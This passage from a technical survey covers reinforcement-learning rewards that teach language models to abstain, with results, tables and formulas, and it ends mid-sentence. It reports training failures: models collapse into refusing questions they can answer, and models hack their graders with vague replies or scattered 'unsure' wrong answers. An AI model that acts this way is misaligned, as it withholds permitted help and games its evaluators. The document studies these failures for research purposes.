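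Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a group containing only errors and abstentions has the same advantages for every positive λ. For instance, an abstention grouped with three errors gets an advantage of +1.73 whether λ is 0.1 or 100. The size of the penalty therefore matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes. When the penalty is very high, as in the last row of the table, the correct answer earns barely more credit than the abstention, so training does little to favour finding the answer over giving up.

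### Fewer wrong answers, and what they cost

Wei, Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the best-known test of this reward in *TruthRL*. They set λ = 1 and trained two open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets not used in training: Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of real Google queries, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each answer matched the reference.

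The next table gives the percentages of CRAG questions that each model got right and wrong. The remainder are abstentions.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 48.8 right, 43.5 wrong | 60.3 right, 39.5 wrong | 56.6 right, 19.4 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieval | 49.0 right, 38.4 wrong | 53.7 right, 45.3 wrong | 50.4 right, 17.3 wrong |
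| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 40.1 right, 44.5 wrong | 42.8 right, 57.2 wrong | 38.7 right, 16.3 wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 30.6 right, 48.1 wrong | 35.3 right, 64.5 wrong | 24.9 right, 8.7 wrong |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every row. Compared with the untrained models, accuracy with retrieval rose by 7.8 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen. Without retrieval, it fell by 1.4 points for Llama and 5.7 for Qwen. Averaged over all four test sets, accuracy with retrieval rose by 6.7 points for Llama and fell by 1.0 for Qwen, while accuracy without retrieval fell by 1.1 and 4.1 points, respectively.

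That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because any reinforcement learning on these questions would have made the models better at answering them. The middle column shows the results of the same training with a right-or-wrong reward. Compared with those results, the three-way reward lowered accuracy on CRAG by 3 to 10 points and errors by 20 to 56 points. At λ = 1, the reduction in errors outweighs the loss of accuracy.

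The models also abstained in sensible places. On a hard part of CRAG where almost no method found the answer, the trained Llama abstained on 84.5% of questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the version trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time. On questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", Llama's errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5% but its abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the gain came from better answers. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, both models still scored slightly below zero at λ = 1 with or without retrieval, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

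Wei and colleagues compared their method with several others. Some of these required knowing which questions lay outside each model's knowledge, so they sampled 256 responses to every training question and counted the question as unknown if none was right. One baseline trains the model to imitate the reference answers, with "I don't know" substituted for the answers to unknown questions. This is a version of R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Another trains the model to imitate its own written reasoning, using a chain that ends in "I don't know" for each unknown question and one that reaches the right answer for each of the rest. On CRAG with retrieval, Llama's utility at λ = 1 was 0.15 with R-Tuning and 0.37 with the three-way reward. Without retrieval, however, Qwen did slightly better with R-Tuning than with the three-way reward on NQ and MuSiQue.

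They also tried direct preference optimization, using pairs in which the preferred response to an unknown question was "I don't know". The resulting model's average utility with retrieval was −0.10, compared with 0.26 for the three-way reward. Building new pairs from the updated model raised it to 0.13 by the third round, but it fell to −0.02 in the fourth. Computing rewards on the model's current responses seems to matter, because what the model knows and how often it abstains both change during training.

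The default method doesn't use the 256 samples. A richer variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the probe had marked as unknown. This lowered utility on CRAG from 0.37 to 0.33, perhaps because the probe describes the model as it was before training. Three other variants added a reward for the quality of the written reasoning, as judged by a language model. None outperformed the plain reward, although one improved the reasoning scores.

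Finally, Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, r, while keeping 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Answering then has the higher expected reward when p > (1 + r)/2, which is equivalent to an error penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). They tried r = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, equivalent to λ = 1/3, 1 and 3, and concluded that 0 works best. But they scored all three models at λ = 1, which favours the model trained with r = 0. At λ = 3, the model trained with r = 0.5 scores best, at +0.03 against −0.02. This supports matching the reward to the intended use more than it supports always using 0.

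The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Qwen2.5 32B gained 11 points of utility on CRAG, while the four smaller models gained between 22 and 32. For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3% and accuracy hardly changed.

### A different model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models across a wide range of error penalties. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same three-way reward but also subtracts half the error penalty when a response is in the wrong format. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 80,000 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of five to seven islanders were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. They trained the model six times, with the error penalty λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

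With no penalty (λ = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues report that errors fell below 2% at every penalty from 1 upwards, though their figures for λ = 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions) imply an error rate of about 3%. With penalties from 1 to 5, the models abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At λ = 10, more than 99% of the answers the model gave were right, but at λ = 20 training collapsed and the model abstained on every puzzle.

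A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at only 50%, but it produced a model whose answers were right about 95% of the time. This is possible because the threshold is a minimum, and few of these puzzles are likely to fall near it. A model that has worked through a seven-person puzzle properly will usually be right, while a blind guess has one chance in 128 of being right. With so few borderline cases, even a modest penalty removes most errors.

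Competition maths is less clear-cut. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, with these results:

| Training penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
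| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced errors by 5.2 points and correct answers by 0.9 points. The last increase in λ reduced errors by 2.5 points and correct answers by 19, so the model lost nearly eight correct answers for each error it avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does about eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model at every penalty to see whether the model trained with a given penalty did best at that penalty. On the logic puzzles this was nearly true. The λ = 0 model had a utility of 0.84 with no penalty for errors and −2.36 at a penalty of 20, where the λ = 10 model scored 0.56. On MATH, the model trained with the same penalty scored highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, the model trained with the next lower penalty scored highest, by about 0.01 or less.

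Only some of the caution at high penalties was justified. The λ = 10 model always abstained on two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved 86% and 88% of the time, which is right because both rates are below the 91% threshold. But it also abstained about 70% of the time on two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved every time. Its stated reasons for abstaining aren't a reliable guide. In 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the most common explanation (59%) was about effort or time, such as "This is taking too long". The experiment cut off responses at 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), so "I don't know" partly meant that the model was unlikely to finish.

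Training one model per penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model can collect most of the reward by ignoring the stated penalty and acting as if it were always 3.6, the average. A model trained with the penalty fixed at 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on varying penalties. These results make it less likely that one model could adjust to whatever penalty a question states, although a larger model or a different training method might do better.

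### An abstention has to occur before training can reward it

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) showed how much the format of the question matters. The researchers kept the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The last two columns give the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

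| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Answer threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstained more as the reward rose, and the thresholds explain much of the pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite gets about 47% of these questions right. Once the threshold passed 47%, abstaining was better than answering on a typical question, and Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78%. Qwen, which starts at about 67% accuracy, changed more gradually.

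It is less clear whether the training improved Qwen. Before any training, when offered the fifth option, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with an abstention reward of 0 lowered its accuracy by about ten points and barely changed its error rate. The version trained with a reward of 0.3 made far fewer errors, but at λ = 1 its utility was 0.38, the same as the untrained model's. It was clearly ahead only at λ = 1.86, the penalty that corresponds to its training reward, where it scored 0.29 and the untrained model 0.15. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

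Granite didn't learn to abstain on MATH, where the model writes its own answer. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never answered "I don't know". Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt allowed it to. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. On the medical questions, "I don't know" was one of the listed options, and Granite chose it 6.6% of the time before training. If those choices were spread evenly, about two in five groups would contain at least one.

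### Supervised examples as a first stage

One way around this problem is to first train the model to imitate examples that contain "I don't know". Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with that phrase, trained Granite on the result and then applied reinforcement learning. On MATH, with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model now abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and 26% wrong.

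On these figures, the two-stage model is not the best choice at any penalty λ. They present it as a success because errors fell by about half from the untrained model's level. But reinforcement learning alone had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, and the two-stage model beats that only when λ is above about 3.9, where both have a utility far below zero and always abstaining would be better. The first stage got abstentions into the training data, but it did too much damage to the model's answers.

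In Jha and colleagues' experiment, R-Tuning was a worse first stage than random labels on MATH, even though it attaches "I don't know" to questions the model actually fails. The model got 21.3% of questions right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too many abstentions after imitation. The model abstained about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the random labels, and reinforcement learning couldn't undo this.

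Used on its own, R-Tuning tends to work on questions like those in its training data and to refuse far too much elsewhere. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) used it to train Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. R-Tuning beat the paper's own method on new ParaRel questions, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68.4% to 26.3%. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on NQ and tested the model on multiple-choice science questions. The model abstained on 87.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems. These failures are large and consistent, although all three groups were comparing R-Tuning with their own methods and so had little reason to tune it carefully.

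Gao and colleagues argue that imitation teaches a pattern of refusal instead of a rule for when to refuse. The labels also reflect what the model could answer before training, and they aren't updated as that changes. Neither problem rules out a light first stage of imitation, used only to make abstentions common enough for reinforcement learning to reward the right ones and discourage the wrong ones. If abstentions are again assumed to be spread evenly across questions, with eight responses per question, a 10% abstention rate puts at least one abstention in 57% of groups, and a 20% rate does so in 83%. Jha and colleagues also suggest trying 10–20% random abstentions instead of 30%, but nobody tested a rate that low in these experiments.

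### Finer signals of uncertainty

The plain three-way reward gives every abstention the same score, whether the model was close to knowing the answer or had no idea. Two methods try to distinguish these cases by using the other responses in the group as evidence of what the model knows.

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, checks whether any of the eight responses to a question is correct. If one is, the question counts as within the knowledge boundary, and abstentions get −1, the same as errors. If none is, abstentions get +1. This is the same idea as the 256-sample probe, but the estimate is updated as the model learns. Training has two stages. The first uses a right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions, so that the model practises answering before it learns to abstain. The second uses the new reward for all of them.

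The method penalizes guessing only lightly. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and the question will then count as known. When the other seven responses are all attempts, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the model's chance of being right exceeds about 20%, which is equivalent to an error penalty of only 0.25. That threshold rises as the model abstains more. It also depends on the number of samples. With four per question instead of eight, Gao and colleagues' model abstained far too often, and its accuracy on NQ fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

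They compared the method with other rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B on NQ. The utility columns follow from their figures.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Utility at λ = 1 | Utility at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 | −1.27 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +0.13 | −0.75 |
| Plain three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 | 0.00 |
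| KARL's reward, one stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | +0.22 | −0.06 |
| KARL's reward, two stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 | −0.07 |

The full method kept more correct answers than the plain reward but also gave more wrong ones. Its utility is higher up to a penalty of 1.5 and lower above that. KARL's reward on its own performed about as well as the plain one, so most of the gain in accuracy comes from the two-stage schedule. Training with a right-or-wrong reward on part of the data and then switching to the plain three-way reward would probably give some of the same benefit, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

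The plain reward also reduced accuracy more in Gao and colleagues' experiment than in Wei and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on NQ fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, with abstentions on 83% of questions, whereas Wei and colleagues saw a drop from 27.7% to 23.5%. The two groups trained on different questions. Wei and colleagues also let the models reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues limited them to 64 tokens without reasoning. The size of the drop evidently depends on such choices as well as on the reward.

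Gao and colleagues found a loophole that affects any three-way reward. When a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model in training learned to write vague replies. The grader could count these as correct if they happened to include the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers closed the loophole by first searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the responses without them to the grader.

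An and Xu's method, FiSCoRe, judges each answer separately. The model gives an answer and then says "sure" or "unsure", and the researchers treat "unsure" as an abstention. For each question, they draw ten responses and group the answers that mean the same thing. A response earns a point for "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and for "unsure" if it doesn't. The model can therefore earn credit on the same question for being sure of a common answer and unsure of a rare one.

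A model that repeats the same misconception ten times earns full credit for being sure of it, because its answers agree. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for correct answers. Without it, the model learned to earn credit by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". The results improved steadily as they raised the weight of the accuracy reward.

An and Xu judged FiSCoRe by a combined score for continuing to answer questions that the original model got right and abstaining on those it got wrong. On three sets of questions unlike the training data, FiSCoRe beat both R-Tuning and a version of GRPO whose training signal was one uncertainty score per question. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, FiSCoRe scored 70.8 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for R-Tuning and 65.0 for GRPO. But FiSCoRe also lowered the share of NQ questions that Llama answered correctly, from 37.1% to 21.7%.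 It may work better on unfamiliar kinds of questions than the alternatives, but An and Xu didn't compare it with the plain three-way reward, so it's unclear how much the finer signal adds.

### Choosing the penalty

The trainer can start by setting λ according to the harm a wrong answer would do, which also sets the answer threshold. The trainer should then sample several answers to each training question and compare the starting model's success rate with that threshold. If the model falls below the threshold on nearly every question, as Granite did on the medical exams, it will learn to abstain on nearly all of them. The model will learn never to abstain if even a blind guess clears the threshold.

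It's also worth checking whether the software divides advantages by their standard deviation. If it does, raising λ changes nothing in groups with only two kinds of outcome, so it has less effect overall than the formula suggests.

The training penalty λ that produces the most useful model may differ from the penalty that reflects the actual harm of an error. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing λ by experiment, using questions kept out of training to measure the error rate, the abstention rate, accuracy among the answers given and utility at the intended penalty. In their MATH results, if an error loses three points, the model trained at λ = 1 has a utility of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for λ = 2 and 0.66 for λ = 5. Setting λ to 3 to match the intended penalty might therefore have produced a more cautious but slightly less useful model.

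A practical approach is to train models at two or three penalties around the intended one, then score them all at the intended penalty, alongside a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward and the program that always abstains. Starting with the lower penalties makes sense because on MATH, λ = 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point, whereas on the logic puzzles, λ = 20 produced a model that answered nothing.

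## How training can end in refusing everything, and how to prevent it

Trainers use a three-way reward to make a model abstain on questions it would probably get wrong, but the training can make it abstain too often. Mohamadi and colleagues' model stopped answering all logic puzzles at an error penalty of 20, which could look like a sensible response to such a harsh penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also stop answering questions on which it would still gain points, and that the KL anchor does little to prevent this.

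### How the collapse happens

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard and the model gets 25% of them right, while the other 20% are easy and it gets 95% of them right. At λ = 4.5 the answer threshold is 82%, so the best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, while answering an easy one gains only 0.7. A model that starts out answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, so early in training it mostly learns to answer less.

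The model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from the hard questions also makes it abstain more on the easy ones. Rewards for answering easy questions should correct this, but only while the model still answers some of them. If it answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight responses contain only abstentions, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model only weakly discourages abstaining every time, even though the starting model answered nearly everything. The penalty is averaged over the responses that the trained model now writes, and almost none of those are answers, so constant abstention adds only a fixed and fairly small penalty.

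Che and colleagues prove all this for a simplified model, in which collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, because average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold.
- The questions share one bounded signal. A single number, confined to a fixed range, determines how likely the model is to answer each question.
- Abstention is a discrete action that the model can choose during training.

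If any one of these conditions is missing, the simplified model doesn't collapse. For instance, if each question had its own switch, nearly all of them would settle on the correct side of the threshold. The first condition is probably common when the questions are hard. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a test that scores models at λ = 1. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

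### Why the anchor fails along with the reward

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). Let m = p − λ(1 − p) be the average score for an answer. The expected reward is a × m, and its slope with respect to v is a(1 − a)m. If v₀ is the starting model's value of v and β is the anchor's coefficient, the anchor pulls back with a force of βa(1 − a)(v − v₀). The total push on v is therefore

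a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor outside the brackets is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. It multiplies both terms, so the anchor weakens along with the reward. The distance v − v₀ grows as answers become rarer, but far too slowly to make up for the shrinking factor.

The anchor also does little to discourage total refusal. If the starting model answers a fraction a₀ of questions, a model that always abstains has a KL divergence of ln(1/(1 − a₀)) from it, which is about 2.1 when a₀ is 88%. With the coefficient of 0.04 that Terven and colleagues used, the penalty is less than 0.1 points per question. In the example above, the model gains about 2.1 points by no longer answering.

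An entropy bonus, which trainers sometimes add to keep a model's responses varied, contains the same vanishing factor. In theory, reversing the KL divergence so that it averages over the starting model's responses would work better, because the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero. Standard training doesn't use that version.

As the model collapses into refusing everything, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/t after t training steps. On a chart, this looks like steady improvement. The model can eventually recover by learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation required.

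### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO adds a distortion of its own when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one error. The average reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the error's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) ÷ (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The penalty λ cancels in any group made up only of errors and abstentions, so setting it to 1 or 9 gives the same result. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +√7. Being right therefore counts exactly as much as being wrong, so training favours answering whenever p, the chance of being right, is above 1/2. The effective penalty is 1, whatever value the trainer chose.

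This happens once the answer rate falls well below 1/G, where G is the number of responses in a group, because a group that contains any answer then usually contains only one. At λ = 4.5, the model learns to answer questions that it has a 50–82% chance of getting right, which the reward was meant to discourage. When answers are more common, the intended penalty applies and the model learns to abstain on these questions instead. If the model could adjust its answer rate separately for each question, the rate on these questions would settle at around 1/G, so the group size would determine how often the model abstains.

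The model can still collapse with the lower threshold. In the example, average accuracy is 39%, so single answers still push the model towards abstaining overall. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended threshold, since a lone error then has an advantage of −7λ/8 and a lone correct answer has +7/8, but it doesn't remove the factor a(1 − a).

Dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which every response earns the same reward and samples new ones, doesn't help either. It makes each update larger, but Che and colleagues show that the reward moves the model by the same expected amount for each response generated.

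### Collapse within ten updates

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B three times at λ = 4.5 on short factual questions. On 80% of the questions the model's accuracy was between 15% and 35%, and on the other 20% it was at least 90%. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that the model would answer. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the GRPO distortion can't explain the results.

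On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median answer probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When the researchers made the model answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else, including the anchor, the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions, so the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. By the end of the main runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

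A single run with the 7B model started out more cautious, and with the option to refuse, the model initially answered 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten updates. Its answer probability stayed around 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates and recovered before update 8,000. Even then, the average answer probability on the easy questions was only 0.65, although the median was back to 1. Terven and colleagues trained for 252 updates in total, and a run of that length would have ended before the recovery.

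These experiments used a mix of questions designed to cause a collapse, and an artificial choice between two markers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found the same failure on ordinary school maths problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70% of the training problems right, so answering everything would break even at λ ≈ 2.3. At about four times that penalty, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs. At λ ≈ 2.9, one run kept answering even though the model's initial accuracy was about four points below the break-even threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race because a model that still attempts problems gets better at them, and its accuracy may pass the threshold before it stops attempting them.

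### Why other models kept answering

TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, didn't collapse, and Che and colleagues offer three reasons. It used λ = 1, so its effective penalty of 1 matched the intended one. Many of its training questions came with useful documents, which may have kept average accuracy above 50%. And a rising reward in a short run can be an early sign of collapse, so it doesn't prove that training is working. I find the last reason weak because Wei and colleagues measured the answers directly, and with retrieval their Llama model still answered 76% of questions.

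An average accuracy below the threshold is a reason to watch a run closely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will end up refusing everything. In Gao and colleagues' test of the plain reward, fewer than half of the model's initial answers were right, so answering everything lost points, yet the trained model still answered 46% of the questions. Perhaps its internal signals separated known from unknown questions well enough for it to drop the wrong answers first.

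### When a model never learns to abstain

The factor a(1 − a) is also tiny when a is close to 1. A model that answers 99.9% of the time is as hard to change as one that answers 0.1% of the time, because the first rarely declines during training and the second rarely answers. This is why Jha and colleagues' Granite model never learned to say "I don't know" on maths problems.

*Mem-π* (2026) directly tests this problem in a different task, where a model generates memories to guide an agent but can choose to generate none. When the abstention token started with a probability near zero, its use rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the rate of a version that started near 50%. That version settled within about 100 training steps.

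In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) produced both failures. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia, and mixed in questions with no answer. Some runs started with reinforcement learning. In others, the model first imitated 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching successfully. The table gives averages over three test sets.

| Unanswerable share of training questions | No imitation: refused | No imitation: right | Imitation first: refused | Imitation first: right |
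|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Without the imitation stage, the model had a slight tendency to refuse when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and it refused half the test questions when 30% were. After the imitation stage, the same unanswerable questions had almost no effect, probably because the model had learned to end every search with an answer and rarely sampled a refusal. A data mix that works for one starting model may therefore have no effect on another, or make it refuse too often.

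### Warning signs in the training logs

Average reward rises both when a model becomes selective about which questions it answers and when it starts refusing everything, so a trainer can't use it to distinguish the two. The most useful additional check is to test the model on a fixed set of questions that the starting model reliably gets right and that are kept out of training.

| Measure | Sliding into refusal | Never learning to abstain |
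|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises from below zero and levels off at zero | Rises only as accuracy improves |
| Answer rate on questions the starting model gets right | Falls quickly | Stays near 100% |
| Groups made up entirely of abstentions | Approach 100% | Near zero |
| Groups with both answers and abstentions | Become rare | Rare from the start |

If the answer rate on the fixed set falls, the trainer can make the model answer those questions anyway. High accuracy would mean that it still knows the answers and has only stopped giving them. Logging the gradients from the reward and the anchor separately also helps, because both shrink in a collapse. A low KL penalty doesn't rule out a collapse, because refusing everything adds so little to it. The 1.5B model collapsed within ten updates, so checking every few hundred would be too late.

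### Making the confidence report compulsory

Che and colleagues' repair is to stop the model abstaining during training. It must answer every question, and training also produces a confidence report c for each one. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αy + 1 − (y − c)².

The first term rewards accuracy, and the rest is the Brier score converted into a reward. During training, every response is an answer that the grader can mark, so there is always evidence of whether the model is right. After training, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

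The weight α has to be greater than 1. Under the Brier part alone, a calibrated model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.79 at p = 0.3 but 1 at p = 0, so the model could raise its reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the figures are 1.39 and 1, so the model gets more reward for being right some of the time than for always being wrong. The reward also has to vary with reported confidence over the whole range. In a simulation where every report below the threshold got the same score, there was again a region without a learning signal.

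With α = 2 and the same mix of questions, training no longer collapsed. In the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy, and a Brier score of 0.05.

These results are better evidence that the repair prevents collapse than that it teaches a model to recognise its errors. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, a system that always reported its average accuracy as its confidence would have had Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.05, about the same as the trained models. The confidence scores came from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity and applied after the question. Che and colleagues didn't test whether a model can learn to write the score itself, which Damani and colleagues trained their models to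 do.

### Preparing the model and the data

A trainer who wants the model itself to say "I don't know" can try to avoid the first condition by removing the hardest questions, which raises average accuracy above the threshold. But this also removes the best examples of when to abstain. Starting with a low penalty for wrong answers and raising it later keeps those examples.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule of this kind on a logic task. The model could get a small guaranteed reward by claiming without proof that a conclusion followed from some rules, or a larger reward by correctly showing that it didn't follow. They first trained the model with rewards only for valid proofs, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, and then switched to the mixed rewards. On problems where the conclusion didn't follow, three runs ended with the model saying so 78–82% of the time. When they used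 the mixed rewards from the start, the model said so 20–47% of the time.

The equivalent for abstention would be to raise λ only when the model's current accuracy is above the new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this, but Gao and colleagues had some success with a similar order, training first with a right-or-wrong reward and then with one that rewards abstaining.

Teaching the model the task by imitation before reinforcement learning can greatly reduce refusals. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried a constant reward for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the imitation stage, a reward of just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions, although a reward that small should favour abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 5%. GRPO probably contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.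 In a group with no correct answers, this makes the push towards abstaining equally strong however small the reward is, and a model that can't yet search well will produce many such groups. After the imitation stage, even with a reward of 0.2, the model refused only 24% of questions and got 49% right.

If the model never abstains, the first stage of training has to supply examples of abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) first trains the model to imitate responses to roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to avoid biasing it either way, and then applies GRPO. Too many abstentions in the imitation stage can do lasting damage, as they did for Jha and colleagues, so it makes sense to check the abstention rate and accuracy before reinforcement learning begins.

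### Rewards that depend on the question

Another approach is to give a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can probably answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimate the model's success rate p on each question before this training and set the basic reward for abstaining to 1 − p^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% success rate, this reward is 0.21 at γ = 0.2, compared with 0.70 at γ = 1. They also lower the reward when a batch contains more refusals than expected from these estimates.

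This prevented collapse even without the imitation stage. At γ = 0.2 the model refused 25% of questions and got 46% right. After the imitation stage the benefit over a constant reward was much smaller, about two percentage points of accuracy at similar refusal rates. The batch adjustment has to act early, because it can't help once the model abstains in every response to a question.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage instead of the reward. It uses the plain reward with λ = 1, calculates advantages as usual, then adds s(1 − 2p̂) to the advantage of each abstention. Here p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right, and s sets the strength of the adjustment. In the earlier group with one correct answer, one abstention and two errors, p̂ is 1/3, so at s = 1 the abstention's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63. The correct answer's advantage stays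 at +1.51. Changing the reward for abstaining directly would have reduced the correct answer's advantage to +1.35, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points when Pan and colleagues tried that method.

The evidence for TIAR is thin. After one run of 20 updates on 656 questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a better abstention score with TIAR than with the plain reward on 17 of 31 parts of AbstentionBench, which is close to what chance would give. Results got worse at s = 0.3 but not at 0.5 or 1, a pattern that could be noise. The method also gives no obvious protection against collapse. If a group contains seven abstentions and one error, p̂ is zero and each abstention's advantage rises from +0.38 to +1.38, so training pushes the model even harder toward abstaining.

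*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines an abstention reward with a check on the model's reasoning. The model works through a problem, writes a short reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, and then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". It earns a reward if its reflection is right about the draft. As in KARL, the model is rewarded for abstaining if none of the sampled responses (here 16) is right, and penalized otherwise. A short imitation stage first teaches the format. To make sure the model sometimes abstains, the prompt at first mentions "I don't know" as an option, and later training removes this cue.

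Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K and tested the two parts separately:

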